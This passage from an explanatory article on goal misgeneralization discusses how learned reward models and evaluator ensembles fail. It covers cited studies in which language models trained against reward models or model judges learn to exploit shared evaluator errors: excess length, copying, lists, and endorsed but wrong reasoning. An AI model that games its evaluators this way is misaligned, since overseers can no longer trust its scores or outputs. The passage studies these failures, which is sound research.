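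They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random, collected 158 attempts, and had GPT-4 choose the better attempt in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a new reward model on these choices and finished training the agent in the original mazes, with the new model as its only reward.

Test reward rose for seven of the ten region sizes, most at size 4, and stayed about the same for the other three. At size 1, the cheese was always in the corner in the mazes where the agent finished training, so even a perfect reward model would have rewarded going to the corner as much as going to the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory appear to have trained only one agent of each kind per region size, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

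The prompt told the language model that the goal was to reach the cheese, so the model did not have to work this out. The method therefore helps when people can describe the goal but cannot compute a reward for it in new levels. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases. Half of the 100 paths did, so guessing would have got about 50 right. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes itself, which suggests that a model can be a useful judge of a task it cannot do.

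A planner might benefit more from the new reward model than the policy did. The model learned from mazes with the cheese anywhere, so a planner that used it directly might head for the cheese even with a region size of 1, though the experiment did not test this. Because the model learned from comparisons between attempts, it could also reward a means as if it were the end, like the preference-based predictors described earlier.

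Judgements from language models can become a target for optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on evaluations of its answers, without reference answers. Its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems improved at first, but fell with longer training while the reward from the evaluations kept rising.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the predicted reward

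These methods change what the evaluator learns. A planner can also keep its evaluator and give less credit to doubtful predictions. This idea is common in offline model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a transition model from a fixed dataset and cannot test its predictions by acting. The agent maximizes a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s,a) estimates the uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and the designer chooses λ. A common way to estimate u is to train an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. The penalty discourages plans that depend on uncertain predictions of the future if the networks are transition models, or plans with uncertain rewards if they are reward predictors.

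The penalty can greatly reduce the effect of random scoring error. In the earlier example with 90 familiar plans (error spread 0.2) and 10 unfamiliar ones (spread 1), all worthless, an unfamiliar plan scored highest in about 97% of decisions. If the planner knows each plan's spread and subtracts λ times that spread from its score, this falls to about 64% with λ = 1 and about 17% with λ = 2.

The drawback is that the planner also avoids good plans that are unfamiliar. With λ = 2, an unfamiliar plan truly worth 1 would score −1 on average, while the best of the 90 worthless familiar plans would score about 0.1. If λ is too high, the agent repeats what is in its data. The constraint that Lin and colleagues placed on TD-MPC2's policy prior has a similar purpose and drawback.

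In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), an ensemble corrected this kind of error in a small grid environment. A single learned reward function gave falsely high rewards to states outside its training data. The agent whose behaviour had supplied the data did well, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward function sometimes went to those states. With an ensemble of five reward functions, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The false rewards differed between the five functions, so combining the functions made those rewards smaller.

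### Five predictors that reward the wall

An ensemble is much less useful if its members have learned the same proxy. Suppose that five reward predictors train on the same corridor levels from slightly different starting weights. Each ends at the nearest weights that fit the data, so each divides the credit in nearly the same way:

| Reward predictor | Wall without a coin | Coin without a wall |
|---|---|---|
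| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With λ = 1, the penalized reward is 0.77 for the wall and 0.17 for the coin. After discounting, the wall nine steps away scores 0.33 and the coin four steps away scores 0.13, so the planner still goes to the wall. No other λ makes it choose the coin. The two shares always add up to 1, so the predictors disagree equally about the coin and the wall, and the penalty reduces both rewards by the same amount. If λ is above 28, both rewards are negative and the planner stays where it is.

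Suppose instead that one of the five gave all the credit to the coin, while the other four gave 0.8 to the wall and 0.2 to the coin. The standard deviation would rise to 0.32 for both places. The average minus one standard deviation would be 0.32 for the wall and 0.04 for the coin, so the planner would still choose the wall. A planner that used the lowest of the five predictions would choose the coin, because the wall's lowest score is 0 and the coin's is 0.2. One dissenting predictor can therefore be enough to change the choice, but only if the ensemble contains one and the planner combines the scores in a way that gives it enough weight.

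A penalty could also depend on how far a state is from the training data. In the corridor, this would make the planner cautious but not correct. The wall without a coin and the coin without a wall would get the same penalty, because each differs from the nearest training state by one unit of the coin feature. With λ below 0.8 the planner goes to the wall, and with λ above 0.8 it stays put. Staying put is better than reaching the wall only if reaching the wall does damage.

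### What trained ensembles agree on

Reward models in an ensemble share some but not all of their mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a language model, from scratch five times with different random seeds. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each model size and task. The tasks were summarizing online posts, answering users helpfully, and writing summaries that were factually consistent with the source.

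All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, but they differed when choosing among new answers. Given 16 answers, two models built on different copies of T5 picked a different best one more than half the time, both for summarizing posts and for answering users. Models built on the same copy agreed more often, so they made a less diverse ensemble.

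Ensembles of five reward models picked better summaries than single reward models did. In tests of the largest reward models, the summary a single model picked from several written by a language model beat an unselected summary from the same language model in 85.3% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble built on one copy of T5 and 90% for an ensemble built on five copies. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the judge was another reward model, larger but trained on the same preferences.

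Subtracting the standard deviation (λ = 1 in the formula above) made little difference. The plain average was usually the best rule or close to it. The penalized version and the minimum were slightly better with smaller reward models on one task, but the minimum was worse overall.

When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to maximize the ensemble's score, the models' outputs reflected mistakes that the ensemble's members shared. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the source. In the human preferences used for training, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more. Length and copying are proxies, and optimization increased both far beyond anything in the data. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and this happened with every member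 of the ensemble.

Another shared mistake was to favour lists, which the human preference data gave no obvious reason to do. Answers to users turned into lists about half the time with the ensemble and with three of its five members, although lists made up roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. Agreement between predictors can therefore be misleading even about features that did not correlate with reward.

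Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all evaluators cannot be detected from their scores alone. Each score is an answer's true quality plus the evaluator's error. If we add the effect of any feature, such as length, to the true quality and subtract the same amount from every evaluator's error, the scores stay the same. The scores are therefore equally consistent with longer answers being better and with every evaluator overrating length.

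Their formulas show how misleading disagreement can be. Suppose J evaluators have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the evaluators' scores from their mean. With five evaluators and independent errors, the variance of the average is 0.2σ² and the disagreement is 0.8σ². With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.92σ², nearly as large as for a single evaluator, but the disagreement falls to 0.08σ². A penalty based on disagreement is therefore smallest when the ensemble's errors are most dangerous.

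In their tests with real reward models, four evaluators reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. They also compared ways of combining five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Averaging the evaluators' scores led to a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and penalizing uncertainty did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. An ensemble beat a single evaluator by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The test was unlikely to show large differences because the small language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

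Using more varied evaluators does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* repeated its experiment with a group of models as evaluators. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The trained model had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the answers were wrong.

Similar evidence comes from the planner TD-MPC2. It trains five value networks, but Lin and colleagues found that it greatly overestimated the return of its policy prior. Shared errors are probably part of the reason, since all five networks learn from the same data and bootstrapped targets.

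### Which new situations a designer has to foresee

An ensemble would give more protection if its members disagreed about the feature that matters in new situations. Training predictors to disagree could produce the disagreement that was missing in the corridor, and a planner could then avoid places that any predictor scores low or ask a person about them. But someone has to provide examples of the new situations for the predictors to disagree about the right feature.

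The other remedies require similar knowledge in a different form. Minimax-regret training protects only against levels that its adversary can find or build. After nine rounds of training against new adversaries, the Go program KataGo was still vulnerable to another one and was somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When GPT-4 was the judge, the experimenters described the goal in its prompt and had to build mazes with the cheese in new places.

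Rejecting unreachable subgoals needs less foresight, but it would not rule out the wall in the corridor. Zhao notes that stopping the generator from inventing subgoals would reduce goal misgeneralization directly, but did not try this.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that other assumptions may be necessary if every training level is consistent with the proxy. It cites work by Trinh and colleagues (2024), in which an agent that detects an unfamiliar situation can accept a penalty to ask an expert for the right action. This would help only if the agent recognizes the situation as unfamiliar. An agent standing at a bare wall might not, since it has seen that wall at the end of every training level.

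*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its goals in new environments. The study trained agents in more than 100 different ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. If such predictions were reliable, designers could use them to choose which situations to add to training before an agent fails in them.
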